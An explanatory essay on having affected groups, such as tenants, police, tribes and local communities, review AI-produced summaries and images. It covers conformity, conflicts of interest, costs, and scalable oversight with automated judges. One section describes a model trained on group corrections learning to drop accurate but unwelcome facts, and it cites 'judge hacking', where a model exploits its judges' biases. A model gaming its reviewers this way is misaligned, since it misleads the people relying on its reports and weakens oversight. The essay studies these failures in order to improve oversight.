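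Participants have good reasons for some of these changes. In the postpartum depression study, four women gave feedback, either clarifying unintelligible words or altering background details so that readers would be less likely to identify them. None of it affected the analysis. But *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* warns that participants may also revise their words to create a new perspective, which researchers then struggle to reconcile with their existing data.

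Having people check an output soon after it is produced can help to separate a misunderstanding from a change of mind. In the study of older people, the researchers posted each participant a written summary soon after the interview. One participant felt they had misinterpreted her, so they discussed it with her and took her objection into account in their analysis. If she had first seen the summary a year later, it would have been harder to tell whether they had misunderstood her or her views had changed.

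The person's reason also affects what should happen to the text. Suppose that, a week after the meeting, Mrs Petrie contacts the chair about her remark on the lift, which the summary now correctly credits to her.

| What she says | Was the summary wrong? | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "I never said that." | Possibly | Check the recording or ask the people who heard her |
| "I said it, but I meant something else." | Not about her words | Add her explanation |
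| "I've seen the figures and no longer accept the rise." | No | Keep the remark and add a dated note of her new view |
| "Please take my name off it." | No | Remove the name if the summary doesn't need it |

Live correction leaves less time for second thoughts, so people who don't object at the time may still regret what they said. Mrs Petrie might let her remark stand at nine in the evening and realise the next morning how it will look to her landlord. If the chair waited a day before sending the summary to the association, Mrs Petrie could ask for her name to be removed first.

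## Who speaks for the group, and when is a correction a distortion?

The housing association loses very little by taking Mrs Petrie's name off a remark. But suppose the summary also says, correctly, that several tenants shouted at the association's housing officer until she left, and everyone still in the room wants that line removed. A right to correct the summary would let the tenants hide how they treated her. This is the most serious objection to review by the affected group. People may want a flattering account more than an accurate one, and those who turn up to ask for it may not speak for the rest.

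The weight a correction deserves depends largely on what the disputed sentence is about. The table compares the tenants with a police force reviewing an AI report on its officers' use of force.

| Subject of the sentence | Tenants' summary | Police report | Weight of the group's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people understand themselves | Tenants feel resigned to the rise | An officer felt afraid | High, but each person speaks only for themselves |
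| What they witnessed | The treasurer gave a figure of £50 | A man reached for his pocket | That of any witness, to check against records and other people |
| How they treated others | Tenants shouted at the housing officer | Officers held a man down after he stopped resisting | Low, unless other evidence supports it |

### Feelings, events and conduct

If the tenants say they are furious about the rent rise, an outside reviewer has little reason to insist that they are resigned to it. But some self-descriptions include claims that other people can check. The association's accounts would show whether tenants "always pay on time", and a recent arrival may be a better judge than a twenty-year resident of whether the block is welcoming.

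People who witnessed an event can be mistaken, but they are more reliable on some facts than others. Tillinghast (1982), in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, lists 18 details, such as names and numbers, that people cited in San Jose newspaper stories said were wrong, and gives the reporters' responses. Eleven of the details were about the person complaining or came from that person, and the reporters conceded ten of those errors. They conceded only two of the other seven. These are selected examples, and reporters have reasons to deny mistakes, but the pattern supports trusting the treasurer about her own figure more than about what happened at the back of the room.

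The same study shows why a group's account of its own conduct needs outside evidence. A minister complained about a story in which former members of his church described people beating their heads on walls to get rid of demons. He said those present had clearly contradicted this. Tillinghast does not establish who was right, but a joint review by the current congregation would have removed the account of the former members, who were also part of the group the story described.

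People sometimes want a true statement removed for reasons other than vanity. A judge in the study accepted that a story about his ruling on fireworks was factually accurate, but said it made him look insensitive to the fire risk. He had ruled only on the legal issues before him. Adding that explanation would have answered his complaint without removing anything.

Accurate statements can also harm a whole neighbourhood. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Dutch neighbourhood of Moerwijk, where a news search brought up stories about a plague of rats. The rats may well have been real, but a prospective resident could learn little else about the place from those stories. The Glasgow tenants might similarly fear that a line about damp would give their block a bad name. A sensible response would be to keep the line and add context.

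### When the police correct the record

When an AI report describes police officers' conduct, the affected group includes both the officers and the people they stopped. If only the officers review the report, they have the same advantage as the minister's congregation.

Wikipedia provides a real example, although people, not AI, wrote the articles. *New York Police Department computers 'edited Wikipedia pages about Eric Garner'* (Saul, 2015) describes an investigation by the news site Capital New York, which traced anonymous edits to the department's network. Garner, a Black man, died in 2014 after police restrained him in a chokehold. One edit changed "raised both his arms in the air" to "flailed his arms about as he spoke". Another changed a phrase about pushing his face into the sidewalk to one about pushing his head down. The department denied that anyone made the edits at its headquarters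 but told VICE News that officers might have made them elsewhere, so the edits don't show that the department ordered the changes.

The change to Garner's arms is about what happened, so a reviewer could check it against video of the arrest. Changing "face" to "head" hardly alters the facts but makes the force sound milder, so a reviewer who checked each word against the video might miss the problem. Someone who knew Garner, or had been through a similar arrest, would be more likely to object.

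A third edit shows why reviewers should not reject every correction from an interested party. In 2006, officers fired 50 times at Sean Bell and two other unarmed men. The Wikipedia article said that the three men "were shot a total of fifty times", and somebody on the police network changed this to "shot at". The new wording made the police look slightly better, but it also more closely matched the account of 50 shots fired.

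When an AI report covers a use of force, the officers involved should be able to explain what they feared and what they heard over the radio. Their explanation might matter a great deal, but it would not settle how long they held someone down or whether the force was justified. The person they restrained, or that person's family, should see the same passage and have an equal chance to dispute it.

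The housing officer should likewise see the line about the shouting. The caretaker has a similar claim to see the line that affects him. Once the tenants replace the loose coat hook with what the speaker meant, the association will read that somebody thinks the caretaker's job is unsafe. The correction would be accurate, but he may not have been in the room, and the association may be his employer.

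### Rules at Wikipedia and in newsrooms

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline discourages people with a stake in an article from editing it themselves. They should instead disclose their interest and propose changes on the article's discussion page, where another editor can check them. That editor should search for independent sources, make sure nothing important is missing, and look for unnecessary detail that might bury something negative. People may fix very obvious errors about themselves immediately, but government employees should not edit articles about their own agencies.

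Under the guideline, a conflict of interest depends on someone's position, whether or not they are biased, as with a judge married to one of the parties in a case. This is a useful way to explain the rule to tenants, because nobody has to call them dishonest. The treasurer, holding the letter, could correct the £50 on the spot, while someone else would decide what to do about the shouting.

The drawback is that requests can go unanswered, and a right to propose corrections is worth little if nobody has to respond. The Institute for Public Relations' *Measuring Public Relations Wikipedia Engagement* reports a survey with 1,284 responses from public relations staff. Among those who knew the Wikipedia article about their company or a recent client, 60% said it contained factual errors. Of those who had used discussion pages to request changes, 24% never got a reply. The Institute says a follow-up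 survey in 2013 found somewhat faster responses. The respondents had a professional interest in looser rules, and nobody appears to have checked the errors they reported.

News organisations face the same problem before publication. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says journalists do not submit stories to sources for vetting. They may check a quotation or a fact, but must not give the source a chance to alter it to their own advantage. The Washington Post's rule, which Poynter (2012) reproduces, is similar: "Once a quote is on the record, it remains there." But practice varies. Poynter (2020) reports that the broadcaster E.W. Scripps often reads quotations back to sources, and that some reporters have sent a cooperative source the entire story.

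Undark's *Scientists and Journalists Square Off Over Covering Science and 'Getting it Right'* reports that the Post, Discover and Nature bar reporters from showing sources a draft, but editors encourage them to check their understanding, mainly by summarising the material for the source. In Glasgow, the chair could ask Mrs Petrie, "Did you say you'd accept the rise if they mended the lift first?" This would catch a wrong attribution and give her little chance to polish her words. But she would never see the page, so she could not object to a misleading headline.

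Newsroom rules are also written for cases where the person quoted knew they were speaking to a reporter. A tenant who forgot that the notetaker was running has a better case for withdrawing a private remark than a politician who regrets an interview.

### Tribal approval before publication

Some Native American nations go further and require researchers to get their approval before publishing. The National Congress of American Indians' guide *FAQs Partnering with Tribal Nations on Research* (2021) explains that tribes have suffered from the publication of results they did not approve and from harmful interpretations of research. It bases the right to approve on the sovereignty that tribal nations have as governments, which a tenants' association does not have.

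The Navajo Nation formed its Human Research Review Board in 1996, according to *Message from Chair* by the board's chair, Becenti-Pigman. Under the board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators*, staff send each member a copy of the manuscript with a sheet for comments and a vote, and members have a month to respond. The author receives all the comments and revises the paper, which then needs five approvals, not counting the chair's. One member's objection therefore reaches the author without having to win a vote.

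Southcentral Foundation, a Native-owned health organisation in Alaska, reviews research on the people it serves. *Self-Determination in Health Research* (Hiratsuka, Beans and colleagues, 2017) explains that the foundation's reviewers ask whether a study portrays Alaska Native people in an inaccurate, stigmatising or paternalistic way. They give extra scrutiny to topics such as suicide and substance abuse. In 2016 they reviewed 138 submissions, including proposals and finished papers.

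The reviewers also consider whether findings could stigmatise the Native health system. This is a different question, because the organisation runs that system and its leaders sit on the reviewing committees. They can explain how the service works, but they also have an interest in how a study of poor care portrays it. Hiratsuka and colleagues report no misuse of the process, but they also don't say how many errors the reviewers corrected or how many papers the reviewers refused. The article therefore shows that such a system can operate, but not how it affects accuracy.

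There is little other evidence of effects. Relias Media's *Tribal IRBs shape research in native populations* mentions a study of organ donation that improved after both a tribal board and a university board raised issues. (IRBs, or institutional review boards, are research ethics committees.) *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research*, a review of published studies, notes that researchers may misjudge the risks to a community if nobody from it reviews their plans, and that some researchers see the time review takes as a barrier. The Alaskan process takes two months on average, but the manuscript of *Diné traditional medicine use and wellbeing among navajo adults* went to the Navajo board in May 2024 and received approval the following January.

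Requiring a group's approval can also conflict with academic freedom. *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* describes an agreement that allowed a tribal band to block University of Minnesota publications it considered harmful. The researchers thought a complete block unlikely, partly because their data were fairly harmless. The agreement would be harder to reconcile with academic freedom if a study criticised the band's own government.

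If the tenants had this power over their summary, they could remove any mention of the shouting. A right to attach a reply would give them less control, but it would preserve the housing officer's account.

### Whose voices reach the page

Even an honest group may leave some of its members out. The thirty tenants at the meeting may be a small share of the people in the tower, so "tenants accept the rise" could be false even if all thirty agreed. Fewer still may stay to check the draft. If ten of the thirty stay, and chance decides which ten, the probability that none of the three ground-floor tenants is among them is

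(20/30) × (19/29) × (18/28) ≈ 0.28

There is a further 47% chance that exactly one of them stays. In practice, who stays isn't random, since parents may have to leave early and people with a grievance may stay late.

Recruitment can limit which members of a group are heard. Van Iersel and colleagues spent about a year and a half in Lombardijen, a Rotterdam neighbourhood where many residents distrusted officials and researchers. They gained access through local contacts, including two municipal officials and the leader of a neighbourhood watch. Nearly all the people they interviewed about AI-powered cameras came from earlier workshops, the watch group or a litter-picking group. These interviewees knew the area well, but someone who patrols the streets may see cameras differently from a teenager the patrol watches.

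Those who do attend may still keep quiet. A tenant behind with the rent may not want to contradict the chair in front of the landlord's representative, and a newcomer may assume that older residents know better. People also go along with a group when they have nothing obvious to lose. Solomon Asch demonstrated this in the 1950s by asking male college students to say which of three lines matched another in length. Each real participant sat with a group of Asch's assistants, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of 18 rounds. The 123 participants gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those rounds, while people answering alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group.

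When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. This makes the 47% figure more worrying, because a ground-floor tenant who stays alone has no ally. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since real neighbours rarely arrange to give the same obviously wrong answer. But it may also understate it, because participants could see the right answer, and nobody can measure whether damp belongs in a summary.

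Counting votes can also hide the views of a minority that has spoken. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label for each text. When labelling disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, more than 450 of 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority. Careless labelling could explain some of this, but agreement also varied by race, averaging 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a small but statistically significant difference. A dataset that keeps only the majority label hides these differences from later users.

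The same thing can happen to a group of reviewers. In Johnson's workshops, a single verdict on each image would have hidden the disagreements. If the tenants vote on ten lines and the same three people lose every time, the final page will still look like the view of the whole block.

### Private comments, separate sessions and recorded dissent

The simplest remedy is to collect private comments before anyone speaks. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people who wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others' were much less likely to adopt the group's errors. The Navajo board's comment sheets could help in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this. Tenants who find writing difficult would need another way to comment, such as a private conversation or a voice message. Someone also has to read out every comment, or the chair could drop the awkward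 ones.

Separate sessions would give the ground-floor tenants allies and let them speak without the landlord present. In Lombardijen, van Iersel and colleagues held two workshops for residents and students, with 12 and 18 participants, and a later one for 24 decision-makers. They don't report whether the separation made residents more candid. Organisers also have to know which divisions matter, because someone who had never heard about the damp might separate tenants by age and scatter the ground-floor tenants across several groups. Even in separate sessions, a minority can stay silent.

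The group can then record what it failed to agree on. "Three ground-floor tenants reported damp; the meeting did not discuss it" takes one line and doesn't suggest that the other 27 had the same problem. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, with information about their social background where this is safe. Anonymity may protect people well enough in a dataset with hundreds of annotators, but in a tower block, "a ground-floor tenant" might be enough for the landlord to work out who complained.

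Reviewers should check disputed facts before they record dissent. If the letter gives the figure as £15 and one tenant still says £50 after seeing it, the summary should say £15. If a police force disputes how long its officers held someone down, the reviewer should time the video before printing two versions. The record should include dissent when the evidence doesn't settle the question, or when people disagree about what matters.

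### What taking part costs

These remedies all take people's time. Fifteen minutes of discussion among thirty tenants is already seven and a half hours of work, which the association would have to pay for if it hired a checker, and separate sessions would add more. A resident in Lombardijen told van Iersel and colleagues that their work would become "another report that ends up in a drawer at city hall", and suggested spending the researchers' salaries on the neighbourhood.

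Reviewing can be unpleasant as well as unpaid. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) argue in *Provocation* that asking marginalised people to improve AI can be extractive, because it may expose them to demeaning outputs and leave the company with most of the benefit. Drawing on their experience of such projects, they invent the example of Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam who labels photographs for an image generator. The company pays her once and gives her no control over the data or the model. It may then charge her community to use the improved system, and other people may use the system's more accurate pictures to impersonate or mock its members.

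Removing clearly offensive images first, as Thieme and colleagues did, can reduce the exposure. But an outsider then decides what is offensive, and the people described may never learn about the worst outputs.

Leaving people out has drawbacks too. The tribal rules exist partly because outsiders published harmful accounts without asking. Van Iersel and colleagues considered leaving an over-researched neighbourhood alone, but thought this could reinforce the neglect it had already suffered. They picked up litter and joined neighbourhood walks before asking for data. Residents often valued practical help or a free lunch more than credit on a paper, and many came back for later events.

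For the tenants, fairer terms might include payment for long reviews, a limit on how often the association asks, and a promise not to train the notetaker on their corrections without permission. People who decline to review should keep the right to object later. Even an accurate summary doesn't fix the damp, so the association should also report back on what it did about the repairs.

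## Can group review help to oversee AI at scale?

Thirty tenants can discuss one summary in 15 minutes, but the company behind the notetaker may produce thousands a day, so groups can check only a tiny share. How much group review helps oversight therefore depends on which outputs the groups see and whether their corrections can improve the checking of the rest.

### Overseers who lack local knowledge

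Most research on scalable oversight assumes that the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Confirmation bias* (2025) both describe this arrangement, in which the overseer often has help such as debate. Recent tests of such help have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, but weaker AI judges mostly made no comparable gain. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing for opposite sides. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse.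 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four games in which every oversight method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

A person who checks the tenants' summary has a different problem, which is that they don't know the block. Debaters with the recording might point out that three tenants complained of damp, but neither the debaters nor a cleverer judge would know how much the damp matters to the people living with it.

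Progress in AI also affects the two gaps differently. More capable models are harder for weaker judges to supervise, but they may know more about local life. A later notetaker could well recognise the phrase "shoogly peg", for example. The gap in local knowledge will remain for facts that nobody has written down or recorded.

### Four uses for a group's corrections

| Use | What the group provides | Main cost | Main failure |
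|---|---|---|---|
| Final check | A verdict on each important output before release | A new review for every output | Whoever picks the important outputs may pass over the faulty ones |
| Sample | A careful review of outputs chosen at random | Perhaps a hundred or more reviews, repeated when the system changes | Errors that the group misses count as correct |
| Training data | Ratings or corrections for a model to learn from | Hundreds of ratings from each group | The model learns to please the group instead of being accurate |
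| Rubric | Criteria for an automated judge to apply | Workshops for each subject, then very little per output | The judge misapplies the criteria, or the criteria omit what the group disputed |

A final check makes most sense when an error would do a lot of harm and there are few outputs to check. The housing association might ask tenants to approve any summary it will use to decide which block to refurbish. It should choose which summaries to send them by subject, not by how doubtful the text looks, because a summary that leaves out the damp looks routine.

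A sample can show how often other reviewers miss errors. Suppose trained checkers approve 2,000 summaries a year, and the association picks 100 of them at random for tenants to review. The tenants find a fault in 12, and the recordings confirm it each time. The best estimate is that 12% of approved summaries contain a fault the checkers missed, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.064

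The true figure is therefore probably between 6% and 18%. If the tenants notice a fault in only 80% of the summaries that have one, the estimate should rise to 15%. A sample this small is also likely to miss rare errors. If one summary in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 100 will include none of them.

No one in the sample needs to know every right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert. It shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. Mr Lal could supply such a label because he knows he didn't make the remark about the lift, even if he doesn't know who did. The method would need adapting for tenants, though, since someone who regrets a remark may deny making it.

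### Rubrics from three communities

Johnson and colleagues tested whether an automated judge could apply what a group knows. They recruited 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community considered two objects.

- **UK:** the guide cane, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- **Tamil Nadu:** the pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the mridangam, a double-headed drum.
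- **Kerala:** the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat also known as a snake boat.

The researchers describe the live online workshops as hour-long, although their appendix lists 45 to 90 minutes for the UK sessions and 120 minutes for the Indian ones. In the UK, each blind participant met the facilitator with a partner of their choice, usually a sighted friend or relative. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five. The UK participants received £75 and the Indian participants received 500 rupees (roughly £4 to £5).

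The study had five steps:

1. Participants considered 10 images of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object. They said whether each image was fit to show the public, and why. Blind participants heard a written description of each image.
2. They listed what a good picture of the object must show.
3. The researchers turned the answers into yes-or-no criteria, keeping the five to ten features that participants agreed were most essential. An image passed only if it met every criterion.
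4. The researchers generated 300 new images, 50 of each object, using five image generators.
5. A researcher who had run the workshops for that object scored its images by the rubric. GPT-4o scored the same images five times.

Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images overall, ranging from 13% for the snake boat to 63% for the board game. The researchers left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. A red band often signals that the user is deafblind, so a picture could pass the rubric and still mislead an informed viewer about the person holding the cane. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only agreed criteria risks repeating dominant views.

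GPT-4o did worse when it wrote rubrics without the workshops. Its rubrics required the guide cane to have a red band and the braille notetaker to have a screen, which is no use to a blind person. But its rubric for the Kasavu saree largely matched the community's. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing members a machine-written rubric first and holding full workshops only if the members find serious mistakes.

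### The snake boats

GPT-4o and the researchers agreed on 78% to 88% of the new images, depending on the object, but these figures are misleading when nearly every image is bad. The researcher approved none of the 50 snake boats, so a judge that rejected every boat without looking would have agreed with the researcher 100% of the time. GPT-4o agreed on 83% of the boats. It approved the other 17%, or eight or nine boats in an average run, and all of those approvals were wrong by the researcher's standard.

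The published figures also show how many of GPT-4o's approvals were right for the other objects. For the braille notetaker, the researcher approved 8% of the images, GPT-4o agreed on 65% of those, and GPT-4o approved 20% overall:

0.08 × 0.65 / 0.20 = 0.26

Only about a quarter of its approvals were right. The last two columns of the table come from calculations of this kind.

| Object | Researcher approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything | GPT-4o's approvals that were right |
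|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 76% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 26% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 36% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

The guide cane was the only case where GPT-4o clearly beat a judge that always says no. GPT-4o was good at colours, agreeing with the researcher on whether a cane had white sections in 98% of images. It was much worse at shapes. The boat's stern must be a straight, pointed tip angled slightly upward. The researcher saw this in 2% of the images, and GPT-4o in 59%.

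No workshop participants scored the new images, so the researcher's scores may not match what people in Kerala would say. In the workshop, most participants approved four of the 16 boat images, counting "needs improvement" as approval, but only one image passed the rubric. The two verdicts differed on three images, which must all be boats that the participants accepted but that failed the rubric. The rubric seems to have been stricter than the people who helped to write it, and they might have accepted some of the boats that GPT-4o approved.

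Johnson and colleagues checked all six rubrics this way, and the results matched the majority view on more than 80% of the workshop images. But they had used the same images to build the rubrics, so the match could be worse on new ones. They say that new images and new judgements would have made a better test.

The rubrics also left out some of what the participants knew. A colleague who had not met them applied the rubrics to the same 300 images and agreed with the first researcher on 88% to 100% of images for five objects, but on only 64% for the guide cane. One of the two raters had read "sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two white sections. Clearer wording would fix that, but for the saree, the first researcher had to remember what participants meant by "heavy" embellishment.

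### Newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer model. Three studies from 2026 used newer judges on similar problems.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes. Each person scored 40 stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted its culture. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, used the same scale.

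The judges' scores correlated closely with those of Luo participants in Kenya (0.82 to 0.89). For AmaXhosa participants in South Africa, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Disagreement among the participants can't explain the difference, because the two groups were about equally consistent.

The judges also scored some communities' stories too high and others too low. Participants from the Xichangana community in Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5, and one complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. The judges scored those stories 35 to 45 points higher. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. A developer therefore can't correct a lenient judge by subtracting the same number from every score.

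The judges in this study had a general rubric and no examples from the communities. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such examples help. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on questions that the two cultures tend to answer differently. For example, Americans may see a convenience-store meal as poor food, while people in China may see it as fresh and reliable. Each group was fairly consistent, but the correlation between the groups' ratings was slightly negative (−0.12).

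Six AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rarely used the bottom of the five-point scale. Americans gave 213 of the images an average of 2 or less, but the judges rated those images that low only 10% to 24% of the time. Overall, the judges' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators, partly because the Chinese annotators were more lenient on most of the disputed images. Showing the judges five rated examples from one of the groups increased this tilt toward the Chinese ratings. A high rate of "agreement with humans" is therefore not very informative unless the developer specifies which people the judges agree with.

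Newer judges also misread explicit criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research and coding tasks in which judges overlooked a stated requirement or added one of their own. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right safeguard because it did not call the safeguard necessary. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored answers higher than the human annotator did on every measure.

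### Image libraries and trained judges

A community can also show a judge what it wants through pictures and ratings. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* describes software that helps advocacy organisations, including the three whose work Thieme and colleagues studied, build image libraries. Members choose a few pictures that matter to them and explain why, which helps them settle on themes such as work or family life. They then collect about 400 real photographs and describe what is important in each. Black people with albinism, for example, might point out a hat worn for sun protection, or someone sitting close to their work because of poor eyesight.

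The organisation owns the library and decides who may use it, and people can have their pictures removed. Removing a picture would not by itself undo its effect on a model already trained on it, so the terms of use should also cover retraining.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) used three of these libraries to build automated judges. The researchers took 100 descriptions from each library and used three generators to make one image each from every description. The person leading the library work then rated the images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-Multimodal, on the ratings. They aimed for 300 ratings per community, but one community provided fewer, and its judge was unreliable.

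The researchers then tested the judges as filters on new images. Without the training, the model let through 95% to 100% of the images that the community leads rated 1 or 2. With it, the model let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the images rated 4 or 5. This is a large improvement, but not enough to replace human review. If a batch were half bad and half good, about a fifth to two-fifths of the images that passed would still be bad.

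The comparison is with the same small model before training, so it doesn't show that a trained judge would beat GPT-5.5. The trained judges also agreed with the leads more than the best ready-made alternative in the study (LLaVAScore) did, but those differences were not statistically significant.

Each judge learned from one person, who also rated the test images. The leads had consulted their members while building the libraries, so their ratings reflected more than their own taste, but a single score can't show where members disagree. Even the lead of the Kenyan organisation for blind people was only moderately consistent when rating images again, with a weighted kappa of 0.54.

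### When a model learns to please the group

These judges measure how a community wants to appear, which is a reasonable standard for invented pictures but a poor one for records of real events. Participants in Johnson's workshops preferred to see braille notetakers with braille keyboards, partly because they wanted more public investment in accessible technology, but many real notetakers have ordinary keyboards. An image generator could reasonably follow that preference, but a captioning system would be wrong to describe an ordinary keyboard as a braille one.

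The same could happen if the company trained its notetaker to write summaries that tenants correct less often. Corrections could fall even as the summaries became less accurate. Suppose tenants object 80% of the time when a summary accurately mentions shouting at the housing officer, and 5% of the time when it leaves the shouting out. The model would then score better by leaving it out. It would also learn to leave out damp that affected only a few ground-floor flats, because most tenants would not notice the omission.

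*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* uses the term "judge hacking" for a model learning to exploit its judges' beliefs and biases. Bias can also spread through an automated judge without any intent to deceive. Lee and colleagues warn that if developers train a new model on an automated judge's scores, the judge's cultural bias can carry over into that model.

The company could reduce the risk by training only on corrections that a recording or document confirms, and including corrections from the housing officer and others the summary describes. It should also test each new version on meetings whose content it already knows, and count omissions as well as false statements. If tenants make fewer corrections but omissions rise, the model is probably learning to please the tenants.

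### Reports from users

All four uses depend on someone deciding what the group should look at. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), users of an image generator look for problems themselves through an online system. They can compare the results of different prompts side by side, read what other users have found, and file a structured report, which other users can then discuss and verify.

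In an early test, one person asked for "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and later "in Africa" to see how the pictures changed. People also tended to notice more when they drew on their own lives. For example, one person had more to say about pictures of places where they had lived.

Forty-five people used the system for three weeks to look for harms in Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry then saw the results. They found them insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work. This is good evidence that developers would find such reports useful, but not that the reports are right or that experts would have missed the same problems.

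Reports from volunteers can't provide an error rate, because people look where they expect to find errors. The reports are more useful for deciding what to measure next. If several tenants reported that summaries left out damp, the association could add that omission to the rubric and check a random sample of older summaries for it.

### What discussion costs

Khadar and colleagues note that participants in Schaekermann's annotation study spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items. For a group of three, that is 12 person-hours, or 1.2 per item. This is a high estimate, since four hours was the maximum and may include waiting between rounds. The pairs in the *Cicero* experiment spent only about 7.5 minutes combined on each discussion.

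Suppose a housing association runs 100 blocks, each with a monthly meeting. It receives 1,200 summaries a year, each with 20 lines, and pays reviewers £15 an hour.

| What the reviewers discuss | Lines a year | At 1.2 hours per line | At 7.5 minutes per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line of every summary | 24,000 | 28,800 hours, £432,000 | 3,000 hours, £45,000 |
| Four doubtful lines in every summary | 4,800 | 5,760 hours, £86,400 | 600 hours, £9,000 |
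| Four doubtful lines in each of 100 sampled summaries | 400 | 480 hours, £7,200 | 50 hours, £750 |

These figures exclude the time it takes to find the doubtful lines, and they are based on only two or three reviewers. If thirty tenants spent fifteen minutes on every summary, the total would be 9,000 hours a year, or £135,000.

A rubric takes more time at the start but much less per output. Johnson's workshops took roughly 50 to 60 hours of participants' time, including the sighted partners' time, or about nine hours per object. The automated judge could then score any number of images, but rubrics for 1,000 objects would take about 9,000 hours, excluding the researchers' work. Ochieng's focus groups and training sessions would have taken about 150 hours if everyone attended, not counting the time people spent scoring stories on their own.

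People could also check only the images that an automated judge approves. In Johnson's test, GPT-4o approved about 68 of the 300 images in an average run, and about 37 of them were wrongly approved. Reviewing the 68 would take less than a quarter of the work of reviewing all 300, and a careful reviewer could remove every wrong approval. But GPT-4o also rejected about 14 of the 44 images that the researchers considered acceptable, and nobody would see those unless the reviewers sampled the rejected images too.
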